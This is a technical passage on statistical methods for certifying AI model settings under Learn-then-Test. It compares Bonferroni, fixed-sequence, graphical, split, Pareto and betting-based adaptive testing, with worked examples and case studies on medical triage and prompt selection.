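A fixed order can also certify fewer settings than Bonferroni. If the settings make 5, 2 and 4 errors, long reasoning fails with a p-value of 0.062, so the procedure stops and certifies nothing. Bonferroni would have certified medium reasoning.

### Why every test can use the full δ

The true risks and the order determine which bad candidate comes first. Call it candidate b. The procedure reaches later candidates only if b passes, so it cannot certify any bad candidate without also certifying b. Therefore

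P( at least one bad candidate passes ) ≤ P( p_b ≤ δ ) ≤ δ.

If the grid contains no bad candidate, the guarantee holds automatically. Otherwise, the argument requires only a valid p-value for b, the first bad candidate in the testing order, so the p-values may depend on each other in any way. A longer list doesn't raise the failure probability because it still has only one first bad candidate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state the first relation as an equality, but it is only an upper bound, because a good candidate may fail its test by chance and stop the procedure before it reaches b. Their conclusion still holds when the earlier candidates are almost certain to pass and b is only just bad. The failure probability is then close to δ, apart from rounding, whereas with Bonferroni it is usually well below δ.

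Any order is valid if the user fixes it without using the calibration labels. A poor order reduces power but does not affect validity. If there is no natural order, as with differently worded prompts, the user can learn one from separate data.

### When the risk is monotone

Brom and Weigang point out that risk-controlling prediction sets already used a fixed sequence of this kind. When the risk is monotone, the thresholds whose risk exceeds the limit all come last in the sequence, so the method can choose one of them only if the bound at the first of them is too low.

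Stopping at the first failure sometimes excludes no threshold that would have passed. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, raising the threshold never returns a disease to the list. The number of missed diagnoses in the calibration set therefore never falls along the order, so every threshold after the first failure would also fail. With 200 cases and 1,000 thresholds, the user can go as far as the last threshold with 4 missed diagnoses, whereas the Bonferroni correction would allow none.

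The proof above doesn't need a monotone risk. Without one, though, good settings may lie beyond a failure, where the procedure never looks.

### Starting from several places

Sometimes the user expects good settings to lie close together on the grid but doesn't know where. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using several starting points, for example 20 spread evenly across the grid. With 20, the procedure tests the candidate at each starting point at level δ/20, then tests its neighbours in turn at the same level until one fails.

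The first bad candidate in each of these walks passes with probability at most δ/20, so by the union bound the total failure probability is at most δ. This correction divides δ by the number of starting points rather than by the size of the grid. With 200 cases and 1,001 thresholds, a threshold can pass with up to 2 errors if there are 20 starting points, while Bonferroni allows none. The method works best when neighbouring settings make nearly the same decisions, because a setting next to one that passed will then probably pass too.

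In the reasoning example, the user could start at both long and medium reasoning, with a level of 0.025 for each walk. If the settings make 5, 2 and 4 errors, medium reasoning now passes. Short reasoning narrowly fails, because its p-value of 0.026 is above 0.025.

### Passing δ along a graph

Graphical testing is a more general method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues take from medical statistics. The user gives each candidate i a starting share δ_i of the total δ. The user also draws arrows between candidates, with weights g_ij that state what fraction of i's share goes to j if i passes. The weights leaving any candidate add up to at most 1. The procedure then repeats these steps:

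1. Find a remaining candidate whose p-value is at or below its current share, and certify it. If there is none, stop.
2. Give each remaining candidate j an extra δ_i g_ij.
3. Remove i and redirect the arrows that led to it. The new weight from k to j is (g_kj + g_ki g_ij) / (1 − g_ki g_ik).

The numerator in the last step adds the old direct route to the route that ran through i. The denominator corrects for shares that would have gone from k to i and straight back to k.

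Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first candidate starts with all of δ and each candidate passes its whole share to the next. Holm's method is another special case, with equal starting shares and equally weighted arrows between all candidates.

In the reasoning example, the user could give each setting a third of δ, or 0.0167, and draw arrows from long to medium and from medium to short, each with weight 1. Suppose long, medium and short reasoning make 5, 2 and 4 errors. Long fails at 0.0167, but medium passes. Medium's share then moves to short, and the arrow from long now leads directly to short. Short also passes, because its p-value of 0.026 is below its new share of 0.0333.

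The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Certified with 2, 4 and 4 errors | Certified with 5, 2 and 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | long | medium |
| Holm | long | medium |
| Fixed sequence | long, medium, short | none |
| Two starting points | long | medium |
| Graph with equal shares | long, medium, short | medium, short |

The graph does better here partly because of the particular error counts. If all three settings had made 4 errors, the graph would have certified none of them, while the fixed sequence would have certified all three.

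We can see why graphical testing is valid by considering the case where every good candidate has passed and no bad one has. Each bad candidate then has a fixed share, and these shares add up to at most δ. A candidate's share can only grow until it passes, so the first bad candidate to pass must have a p-value at or below its share in that case. By the union bound, the probability that any bad candidate has such a p-value is at most δ.

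Graphs are most useful when a grid has two dimensions. The earlier experiment with unfamiliar images had two thresholds and about a million pairs, so Bonferroni would have tested each pair at a level of about one ten-millionth. One graph that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried divides δ equally among the values of the first threshold. For each value, the share moves from safe values of the second threshold towards riskier ones, and anything left at the end goes to the neighbouring value of the first threshold. Another graph puts all of δ on the safest corner of the grid and spreads it outwards. They recommend it only when the user expects many passes near that corner, and found other approaches more powerful in their experiment.

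### How much does a fixed order gain?

Angelopoulos and colleagues report large gains in power over Bonferroni, but the size of the gain depends on the task. In their labelling experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a model attaches any of 80 labels to each picture. The risk is the average fraction of a picture's labels that are wrong. They calibrated on 4,000 pictures with 1,001 thresholds and a δ of 10%, and tested from high thresholds to low. For a risk limit of 50%, they report how many labels the model attached at different percentiles of the pictures:

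| Method | 50th | 75th | 90th | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 26 |
| Several starting points | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 24 |
| Uniform bound | 5 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 24 |

All four methods control the fraction of wrong labels, so more labels are better. The fixed sequence gains one label on the median picture and two at the far end of the distribution. The gain is small because, with 4,000 cases, Bonferroni only slightly lowers the highest observed risk at which a threshold can pass. By the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, that limit is about 48.6% at the full δ and about 46.9% with Bonferroni. The difference would be much larger with a few hundred cases.

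They also ran a simulation with 5,000 cases and 1,000 settings. The risk was V-shaped, high at both ends of the grid and below the limit in the middle. Neighbouring settings had correlated losses, and δ was 10%. With a 20% limit, the rightmost setting certified by both the fixed sequence and Bonferroni was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the uniform bound certified nothing. Taking the last setting with an observed risk below 20%, which has no guarantee, gave 0.73.

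The tie is hard to reconcile with the stated setup. With 5,000 cases, the fixed sequence should accept settings with an observed risk of up to about 19.0%, and Bonferroni up to about 17.8%. If the sides of the V are straight, the fixed sequence should beat Bonferroni by about as much as the rule without a guarantee beats the fixed sequence. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gain. It does show one limit of the method, since a walk starting at either end of the V would have failed at once.

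### Why bounds for every threshold do worse

A uniform bound holds for every threshold at once, including those between grid points, so the user needs neither a grid nor an order.

For some risks, a simple uniform bound exists. Dorseuil and colleagues consider one for their privacy audits, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It covers error rates that equal the share of cases scoring above a threshold, and adds the same margin to the observed rate everywhere:

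√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This margin equals Hoeffding's margin for a single threshold, so it covers all the other thresholds without getting wider. But as Dorseuil and colleagues point out, it is far too wide where errors are rare. With 200 cases and δ at 5%, Bonferroni with the exact binomial bound would be as loose for a threshold with no observed errors only if the grid had about 3.6 million thresholds.

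Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a bound whose margin narrows when the observed risk is low, but it still did worse than testing. Their proof compares the calibration set with an imaginary second sample and covers every pattern of losses that changing the threshold could produce across both. With 80 labels and a second sample of 4,000 pictures, their formula allows for up to 640,001 patterns, compared with 1,001 tests for Bonferroni. The imaginary sample also adds noise.

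"Learn then Test" calls the result surprising. Graphical testing comes from clinical trials with perhaps four hypotheses, while uniform bounds have a long history in machine learning.

### When one early error ends the search

When the error limit is on selective risk, a single wrong answer at the strictest thresholds, where the model answers very few cases, can end the search before it reaches thresholds with plenty of data.

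Wang and colleagues give this reason for using Bonferroni in their study of unanimous medical answers. The strictest of their 20 coverage levels was 5%, or about 18 of the unanimous MedQA questions in the calibration half. With a 15% error limit and δ split between two groups of questions, a fixed order would need at least 23 error-free answers to pass the first level, so it would have stopped there even with no errors.

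Starting at the 10% level would not have helped much. With about 37 answers at that level, the test allows one error. The level passes 44% of the time if its population error rate is 5%, but only 14% of the time if the rate is 9%, which was the average among the answers that Wang and colleagues eventually accepted. With Bonferroni, they certified thresholds at which 55% of the unanimous questions were answered on average.

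Switching from a fixed order to the Bonferroni correction does not always produce a certified setting. When Wang and colleagues tested all the MedQA questions together instead of by group, Bonferroni certified no setting at any error limit from 5% to 20%. They attribute this to differences in error rate and score scale between the unanimous questions and the rest.

### Skipping thresholds that cannot pass

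Brom and Weigang describe a partial repair. They also start at the highest threshold, but skip every threshold that answers too few cases to pass even with no errors. If the system answers m cases, this means skipping the threshold whenever

(1 − α)^m > δ.

With a 5% error limit and δ = 5%, the search starts at the first threshold with at least 59 answers and, as usual, stops at the first failed test.

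Skipping depends only on the number of answered cases, not on whether the answers were right, and the binomial test is valid whatever that number is. This gives a full proof if the selective risk never falls as the threshold is lowered. If the first bad threshold in the order has enough answers, the search must pass the test there before it can accept any bad threshold, and it does so with probability at most δ. If that threshold has too few answers, the search may start at a later one, which is also bad. Each batch of cases added after the first bad threshold has an error rate above α, because otherwise the risk would have fallen. Given the batch sizes, the later test is therefore no easier to pass than a test of a setting with risk α.

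This proof has a gap when the risk can fall as the threshold is lowered. The first bad threshold tested then depends on how many calibration cases fall in each score range, and those counts can be related to the number of errors. A cautious user can close the gap by fixing the starting threshold in advance, using separate unlabelled cases to check that the model will answer enough of them at that threshold.

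Skipping solves the shortage of data at the start, but the first test can still easily fail. With exactly 59 answers, a threshold passes only if it makes no errors, and one with a true error rate of 2% passes only 30% of the time. If the search starts at 93 answers, one error is allowed, and a threshold with the same error rate passes 44% of the time. At 181 answers, four errors are allowed, and it passes 70% of the time. Starting later gives up the strictest thresholds, but the user would rarely want to deploy those because they answer so few cases.

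Brom and Weigang compared the repaired fixed-order search with the 2017 binary search, which jumps between thresholds and tests each at a much stricter level. Across 12 combinations of model, language and accuracy target, the fixed order let the model decide more requests in 10, tied in one and did worse in one. It did worse with an English version of the open model Laya at a 95% accuracy target, where the model decided an average of 471 of 1,000 requests, compared with 694 under the binary search. Failures among the most confident answers probably ended many of the fixed-order searches early.

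A user in that position could ignore the stopping rule and take the lowest threshold that passes at the full δ, but the guarantee would be weaker. Brom and Weigang prove that this choice breaks the error limit with probability at most δ plus the probability that this rule and the fixed order choose different thresholds. The user can check whether the two rules agree on one calibration set, but can only estimate how often they would disagree on others. For the English Laya, a version of this rule with the uniform prior let the model decide 750 requests. It missed the accuracy target in 3.7% of draws, compared with 2.3% for the fixed order, both below the 5% allowed.

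### Choosing low-risk cancer patients

*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) compares three ways to choose a threshold on a model's predicted survival. The goal is to select as many patients with advanced lung cancer as possible while keeping the rate of adverse events among those selected at or below 10%, with δ also set to 10%. Some patients' follow-up ended before the outcome was known, so the bounds rely on weighted estimates and a normal approximation, and the guarantees are only approximate.

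The pointwise method computes an uncorrected bound for each of 200 thresholds and selects the lowest threshold that passes. The uniform method uses a simultaneous bound for all 200, which accounts for the correlation between neighbouring thresholds. Learn-then-Test tests thresholds along two paths, each at error level δ/2. One path starts at a predicted survival of 90% and moves to lower thresholds. The other starts at 95%, in case 90% is already too risky, and moves down towards 90%.

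In simulated data with known risks, the pointwise method exceeded the limit about 19% of the time at a three-month horizon, almost twice what δ allows. The other two methods stayed within 10%. On real records, with 1,000 patients for calibration and another 1,000 to select from, the average results over 100 random splits were:

| Horizon | Pointwise: patients selected | Uniform: patients selected | Two paths: patients selected | Splits with any selection, uniform | Splits with any selection, two paths |
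|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 788 | 705 | 740 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 446 | 195 | 346 | 85% | 87% |
| 6 months | 76 | 9 | 17 | 29% | 12% |
| 9 months | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7% | 0% |

At two and three months, the two paths select more patients than the uniform method. The advantage is largest at three months, where they select 346 patients instead of 195.

At six months, the methods fail in different ways that the averages don't show. The two-path method selected anyone in only 12% of splits, but when it did, it selected about 140 patients. The uniform method selected someone in 29% of splits, but only about 30 patients each time. A path that passes its first few tests can continue through many more, but it stops if a noisy estimate makes an early test fail. In the simulations, the number of patients selected by the two-path method also fell the most as the calibration set shrank, eventually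 dropping below the number selected by the uniform method.

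## Can extra data or sequential testing reduce the cost of a large grid?

A user with enough labelled data can avoid the multiplicity correction. They search for the best setting on one part of the data, the development split, and then test only that setting on the calibration set, at the full level δ. The test stays at this level however many candidates the search covered. The search can use any method, such as rewriting prompts in response to the errors they produce.

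### Choose on one split, certify on the other

To see why this is valid, hold the development split fixed. The chosen setting λ̂ is then fixed too, and the calibration cases are fresh, independent draws. If the risk of λ̂ exceeds the limit, its p-value is valid, so

P( p ≤ δ | development split ) ≤ δ.

If the setting's risk meets the limit, certifying it is not an error. The probability of certifying a setting whose risk exceeds the limit is therefore at most δ for every development split, and so also on average over all splits.

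Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for calibration. Suppose our user has 400 labelled cases and 100 prompts, with α and δ both at 5%. Testing every prompt on all 400 cases with the Bonferroni correction allows at most 6 errors, or 1.5%. Using 200 cases to choose a prompt and the other 200 to test it allows at most 4 errors in the test cases, or 2%. A prompt with a true error rate of 2% passes the corrected test with probability 31% and the single test with probability 63%.

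The 63% applies only if the user picked that prompt, whereas the correction gives all 100 prompts a chance. Which method is better depends on the rest of the grid. The table shows the probability of certifying at least one prompt if the prompts err independently:

| True error rates of the 100 prompts | Bonferroni on 400 cases | Two splits of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 2%, the rest at 10% | 31% | 62% |
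| One at 2%, the rest at 4% | 51% | 19% |
| Ten at 2%, the rest at 10% | 98% | 63% |

Splitting works well in the first row because 200 development cases are enough to tell 2% from 10%. In the second row, the winner's curse returns because one of the 99 mediocre prompts usually scores best on the development split by chance, and it then has only a 9.5% chance of passing. In the third row, the split tests only one of the ten good prompts, so it loses the other nine chances to pass. If the ten good prompts all erred on the same cases, though, the correction's success rate would drop from 98% to 31%, while the split's would still be 63%.

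An uneven split makes little difference in the first row. With 100 development cases and 300 calibration cases, the good prompt would pass 85% of the time if chosen, but the user would choose it less often, so the overall pass rate would be 66%. A shortlist can help more. If the user keeps the five best prompts from the development split and tests each at δ/5, a prompt passes with at most 3 errors in 200 cases. If all five have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, at least one passes 94% of the time.

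Many users have already tuned their prompts on other labelled examples. They can use those examples as development data, so they don't need to split the new cases and can put all of them into the calibration set.

### Learning a test order

The user can test the runner-up on the same calibration set at the full δ only if the chosen setting passes and they fixed the order beforehand. To fix the order, the user can rank the candidates by their p-values on the development split, a method Angelopoulos and colleagues call split fixed-sequence testing. The ranking doesn't use the calibration labels, so the earlier proof applies.

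Testing candidates in a fixed sequence never certifies fewer settings than testing the top candidate alone. It is no more likely to certify at least one, because both methods begin with the same test and the sequence stops if that test fails. However, it can certify several settings to choose from, some of which may use fewer resources.

Ranking by p-value alone can lose that gain. Suppose a 600-token prompt has a 2% error rate on the development split, a 900-token prompt 2.5% and a 200-token prompt 3%. The 900-token prompt is longer and less accurate than the 600-token prompt, so nobody would deploy it. But the procedure would test it before the 200-token prompt, and if it failed, the search would end with the 200-token prompt untested.

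Pareto testing removes such candidates. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*. The method uses the development split to find the Pareto frontier, the candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective. It then tests only these on the calibration set, in order of p-value. With one risk and one cost, the sequence runs from low-risk, high-cost settings to high-risk, low-cost ones. Noise in the frontier, like a poor testing order, lowers the power but does not affect the error guarantee.

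Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto testing to speed up BERT, a language model that sorts texts into categories. Three thresholds controlled how many words the model dropped, how early it stopped and how many of its internal components it skipped, giving a grid of 6,480 combinations. The risk was the share of texts that the full model classified correctly and the faster one did not. Across five tasks and risk limits from 2.5% to 20%, Pareto testing needed the least computation on average among the methods with a guarantee, including split fixed-sequence testing. Those methods all stayed within the 10% failure probability, while testing each combination at the full δ without correction exceeded it.

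The frontier can also save computation. An optimiser found reasonable settings by evaluating only 50 combinations instead of all 6,480, though the full grid did better at some limits.

### Adding prior knowledge to the order

Testing in a single sequence stops at one unlucky failure, even if good candidates remain. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an extension that arranges the frontier as a graph, with the candidates expected to be most reliable at the top and arrows leading down to less reliable ones. The procedure tests level by level, and a failure rules out only the candidates below it in the graph. The user can build the graph from development data and prior opinions about pairs of candidates, and wrong opinions also lower only the power of the procedure.

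They tested this with a 20% error limit on 100 prompts that asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether a film review was positive. The development and calibration sets each held 1,000 reviews, and they used GPT-4 Turbo to predict which of two prompts would work better. Over 100 random splits, the shortest certified prompt was consistently shorter with the graph than with Pareto testing or ordinary Learn-then-Test.

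But the graph method controls only the false discovery rate, so its certified sets may routinely include a bad prompt. Short prompts are the most likely to be unreliable, so a user who always deploys the shortest could exceed the limit in far more than 10% of runs.

### Evidence as winnings

All these methods fix the number of calibration cases in advance. A user who pays for each test would rather stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but ordinary p-values aren't valid when used this way. Checking the exact p-value after each of 200 cases gives a bad setting many chances to pass, as the many thresholds in *COIN* did, and the failure probability is the same, about 11.7%.

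An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis and can be checked repeatedly as data arrive. It is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because, if that hypothesis is true, the e-value reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

One way to build an e-value is to bet against the claim that the risk exceeds the limit. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

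1 + μ(α − L),

where L is the loss on that case and μ, between 0 and 1/(1 − α), is the size of the bet. The gambler may choose μ from past results but must do so before seeing the next one. If the risk exceeds α, the expected value of this factor is below 1, so the game is unfavourable whatever the bet.

With α at 5% and μ at 0.63, each correct answer raises the wealth by about 3.2%, and each error cuts it by about 60%. With δ at 5%, the setting passes when the wealth reaches 20, which takes 97 correct answers in a row. A setting with a 1% error rate passes after about 140 cases on average, and one with a 2% rate after about 250. With the largest permitted bet, 59 correct answers in a row are enough, the same number as in the exact binomial test, but a single error permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

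The user may stop at any time because no stopping rule can make an unfavourable game favourable. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 still has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. A sequence of wealths whose expected value is at most 1 under any stopping rule is called an e-process, and its value is a valid e-value whenever the user stops. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives a p-value that the user can check after every case.

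### Moving tests to promising candidates

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, keep a separate wealth for each candidate and spend most of the testing on the leaders. Each round has three steps:

1. With probability 1 − ε, pick the uncertified candidate with the greatest wealth. Otherwise pick an uncertified candidate at random.
2. Run it on a new case and update its wealth.
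3. Certify any candidates that pass a multiple-testing rule. With Bonferroni, a candidate passes when its wealth reaches N/δ. Stop when enough candidates have passed or the budget runs out.

The guarantee holds however the user picks the next candidate, provided the new case is independent of the results that led to the pick. Under that condition, a bet on a bad candidate is unfavourable no matter when the user places it.

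The control experiment tested 20 policies for steering a simulated running robot, with a budget of 5,000 episodes, or 250 per policy on average. A policy was reliable if its average reward exceeded 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the family-wise error rate held to 10%, the share of reliable policies that the procedure certified rose from 32% to 85% as the picks became less random. When the requirement applied to the worst tenth of episodes instead of the average, the adaptive version found up to 75% of the reliable policies and ordinary Learn-then-Test found none.

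The prompt experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten short language tasks, with an error limit of 20% and δ of 10%. With ε at 0.25, the adaptive version found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, while random testing found less than a tenth. The adaptive version also found shorter prompts at every accuracy requirement tested. These averages leave out tasks whose final certified set was empty, so a user with a new task should expect weaker results.

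Zecchin and colleagues gave ordinary Learn-then-Test the same betting evidence but had it pick candidates at random, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing which candidates to test. It doesn't show how the method would compare with exact binomial tests, or with using part of the testing budget to find one good candidate and the rest to certify it. The comparison also measures the share of reliable candidates found, which matters less to someone who will deploy only one.

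Farzaneh and Simeone repeated the comparison with 20 settings of a wireless scheduler. Using Bonferroni, the adaptive version took about 335 of the 2,000 budgeted rounds to reach half of ordinary Learn-then-Test's final share.

### When the scores already exist

Adaptive testing reduces the number of rounds, where a round is one run of one candidate on one case. Whether it also reduces the number of labels depends on the task. A robot episode tests only the policy that was steering, so each run avoided saves an episode. When the candidates are prompts for a language model, one labelled question can test all of them, so the user pays for its label once and adaptive testing saves only calls to the model.

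When the grid consists of confidence thresholds, there is almost no computation to save. One run of the model on a case gives its answer and its confidence, which together determine the loss at every threshold. Running the model on 200 cases therefore gives the results for the whole grid.

On such a fixed dataset, betting is also weaker than the exact test. After 4 errors in 200 cases, the wealth in the example above would be about 11, short of the 20 required, although the exact test certifies the setting. With 100 candidates, the exact test with a Bonferroni correction allows one error. Betting would require a wealth of 2,000, but a constant bet can reach at most about 1,000 when there is one error. Betting has less power because it allows early stopping, which doesn't help a user who already has all the data.

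### Combining true labels with machine-made ones

When labels are the main expense, a larger language model can supply cheap ones. Treating these as true would invalidate the test, because the model that makes them, often called a judge, may miss errors or see errors where there are none. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, use a small set of true labels to correct the judge's bias. Their method, R-AutoEval+, pairs each truly labelled case with r unlabelled ones and replaces the loss in the betting formula with

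ρ · (average judged loss on the r unlabelled cases) + true loss − ρ · (judged loss on the labelled case).

The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge counts. If the unlabelled cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, the two judged terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave the true risk, however biased the judge is. The combined value can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the gambler has to place smaller bets.

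A good judge reduces the noise. In an example from Park and colleagues, a setting has a true error rate of 10%, the limit is 12%, and there are ten unlabelled cases for each labelled one. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its labels alone would give an error rate of 18%, but with the best weight it cuts the variance of each observation by about 35%. A judge that is right 99% of the time cuts the variance by 82%, and one that is right 70% of the time cuts it by only 6%. When the margin between the error rate and the limit is this narrow, the number of true labels needed falls roughly in proportion to the variance.

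The user rarely knows how good the judge is, so R-AutoEval+ tries ten values of the weight ρ at once. In effect, it divides the starting wealth equally among them, lets each share grow separately and adds up the results. If the judge is useless, most of the growth comes from the shares that don't use it.

Park and colleagues prove that this needs no more true labels than either ignoring the judge or trusting it fully, but only when δ is sufficiently small. At δ = 5%, dividing the wealth can increase the number of true labels needed. In the worst case, only the share with ρ = 0 grows, and it has to grow from 0.1 to 20. With the bet in the earlier example, that takes about 74 more correct answers than using true labels alone.

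One experiment used R-AutoEval+ to find the smallest compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that lost at most 10% in performance on trivia questions. With 100 to 300 true labels and a good judge, R-AutoEval+ certified smaller models than either alternative. With a heavily compressed judge, it did about as well as true labels alone. In a second experiment, with 25 prompts, 200 true labels and a Bonferroni correction, it found shorter prompts than both alternatives. However, the risk limit in the second experiment was set to the lowest value at which a related method certified something. A user who chose the limit this way, from the same data, would lose the guarantee.

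The largest reported saving comes from Farzaneh and Simeone's wireless scheduler. With 80 true labels, the version that relies fully on the judge certified 94% of the reliable settings, compared with 59% for true labels alone, and R-AutoEval+ soon caught up with it. But they computed the artificial judge's scores from the true losses, so that each corrected observation was 10% actual loss and 90% the setting's true risk. For a setting with a 20% risk, the observation was 0.18 after a success and 0.28 after a failure, both below the 30% limit, so the gambler won every bet. No real judge would be this informative, so the 94% is a poor guide to how many labels a user would save in practice.

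## When is the procedure too conservative to be useful?

Learn-then-Test can return an empty certified set for three reasons. Every candidate may exceed the limit. The calibration set may be so small that even a candidate with a perfect score would fail. Or good candidates may lie so close to the limit that they usually fail by chance. The output is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The user can often tell which problem is likely before collecting any calibration labels.

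### Checks to run before labelling

If every candidate's true error rate exceeds the limit, more labels won't help, and the user needs a better model. The user can check for this with data that are already labelled, such as the examples used to write the prompts. Choosing the candidate with the lowest observed error rate makes it look better than it is, so if even that rate is well above the limit, the procedure is unlikely to find an acceptable candidate. Suppose the best prompt made 10 errors in 100 old cases. A prompt with a true error rate of 5% would make 10 or more errors less than 3% of the time.

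The user can check whether the calibration set is too small with the earlier formula for error-free cases. With ten candidates, a 5% error limit and δ at 5%, a candidate needs at least 104 cases to pass, even if it makes no errors. If the system answers only some cases, this minimum applies to the number it answers, which the user can estimate from unlabelled inputs. For example, a threshold that answers 40% of 200 cases will produce about 80 answers, so it has almost no chance of passing.

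Real candidates make errors, so meeting this minimum isn't enough. The user needs a power calculation to find out whether a good candidate is likely to pass.

### The sample size for 80% power

Suppose a candidate has a true risk r below the limit α. In n cases, its observed error rate varies around r with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/n). By the normal approximation, the corrected test passes observed rates up to about

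α − z₁ √(α(1 − α)/n),

where z₁ is the number of standard deviations below its mean that a normal variable falls with probability δ/N. For the candidate to pass 80% of the time, this cut-off must be 0.84 standard deviations above r. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n ≈ [ (z₁ √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 √(r(1 − r))) / (α − r) ]².

With δ at 5%, z₁ is 1.64 for one candidate, 3.29 for 100 and 3.89 for 1,000. For a true risk of 3%, a limit of 5% and a single candidate, the expression in square brackets is about 25.1, so n is about 630. The table gives the number of cases for other true risks and grid sizes:

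| True risk | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 770 | 1,040 |
| 3% | 630 | 1,850 | 2,460 |
| 4% | 2,740 | 7,780 | 10,260 |

The approximation is about 10% too high for the larger grids when the true risk is 2%, and is more accurate in the other cases. Going from one candidate to 100 roughly triples the number of calibration examples required. Raising the true risk from 3% to 4% more than quadruples it.

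Our user's 200 cases are far too few to reliably approve a setting with a 3% risk. Such a setting would pass 28% of the time if tested alone, 6% on a grid of ten, and less than 2% on a grid of 100. If the system answers only a quarter of cases, the user needs four times as many cases as the table lists, because the table's numbers include only answered cases.

For confidence thresholds, the risk depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. This is often measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) uses the AUC on training data to simulate calibration sets and counts how often the procedure certifies at least one threshold. In one simulation, the model was wrong 16% of the time, the error limit was 12% and δ was 10%. With an AUC of 0.76, about 200 problems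 were enough to certify a threshold in most runs, and about 500 were enough to accept half the answers. With an AUC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough to accept half.

Balaji compared such forecasts with results for seven language models solving school mathematics problems. When the error limit was three quarters of each model's error rate, the forecast probability of a certificate was off by an average of 10 percentage points, and the actual probability averaged 28%. The forecasts are therefore rough, but they ranked the combinations of model and score fairly well.

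### Why a rare certificate deserves suspicion

Low power also makes the certificates that are issued less trustworthy. If the procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 5% and P = 20%, up to a quarter of issued certificates could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Balaji simulated the usual Bonferroni procedure with known risks. In one simulation with 78 calibration problems, it issued a certificate in only 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In another, with 154 problems and a better score, it issued one in 56% of runs, and only 0.3% were wrong. When a certificate was wrong, the true risk was usually only slightly above the limit, typically by 4% to 12% of the limit. For a 10% limit, that means a risk of roughly 10.4% to 11.2%. Even so, a user who expected no certificate but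 got one should consider testing the chosen setting again on new cases.

### Silencing alarms in intensive care

The most detailed measurements of the drawbacks of a large grid come from Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*. They used 5,037 hospital alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of these alarms false. A model estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine, and the system uses this estimate to keep the alarm, silence it or refer it for review. The risk is the share of silenced alarms that were genuine.

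Syed and Yasaei compared two grids. The smaller had 59 thresholds on the estimated probability. The larger combined these with 15 thresholds on a second score for signal quality, giving 885 candidates. With a 5% limit and δ at 5%, even a candidate with no errors needs at least 138 silenced alarms to pass on the smaller grid and 191 on the larger.

They divided the data in five ways and trained three models on each division, which gave 15 runs. In the pooled version, they tested every candidate on about 1,555 calibration alarms with the Bonferroni correction. In the held-out version, they chose a candidate on one half of those alarms and tested it on the other. The results at the 5% limit were:

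| Grid | Runs certified, pooled | Runs certified, held-out | False alarms silenced, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 885 candidates | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 37.7% |
| 59 candidates | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 57.3% |

The last column counts a run without a certificate as silencing nothing. The grids differ in their candidates as well as in the correction. Every candidate on the larger grid requires a minimum signal quality, so none of the 59 simpler candidates is among the 885. Adding the quality score made the correction stricter, and Syed and Yasaei found that the score didn't improve the results at any certified limit.

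Grids that varied only the probability threshold give a cleaner comparison. In the held-out version, the procedure certified 1 run with 3 thresholds, 6 with 8, 7 with 30 and 6 with 59. A grid with too few thresholds can miss the range where good ones lie. The difference between 30 and 59 thresholds is too small to mean much.

Syed and Yasaei then used the selection half of the data to choose the grid as well. For each run, they picked the grid whose best passing candidate silenced the most false alarms on that half, and tested this candidate on the other half. This certified 8 of 15 runs, compared with 1 for the fixed grid of 885, but only one more than the best fixed grid. At a 10% limit, the same rule certified 10 runs, fewer than the 12 certified with the fixed grid of 885. They also devised the rule after seeing the fixed grid do badly, and all 15 runs share one dataset.

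Part of the jump from 1 to 8 comes from a restriction that the guarantee doesn't require. Syed and Yasaei report that a candidate had to pass the corrected test on the selection half before it could move to an ordinary test, at the full 5%, on the other half. Choosing candidates on the selection half needs no correction, so they could have chosen from all 885 by any rule. The single certified run therefore reflects a strict screening rule more than an unavoidable effect of a large grid.

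Syed and Yasaei also considered testing the 59 thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. In 15 of 18 runs, which include three on the dataset's official split, the strictest threshold silenced no alarms, so its upper bound was 100% and the search ended at the first step. They conclude that a fixed order has no power here, but their results suggest that the starting point was the problem. In each of the 17 runs where any threshold passed the corrected test, the passing thresholds formed one unbroken stretch. A search that began inside that stretch would have certified the rest of it. The stretch's position varied between runs, so the user would have to choose the starting point from separate data, for example at the first threshold expected to silence enough alarms. They did not run the search in the opposite direction.

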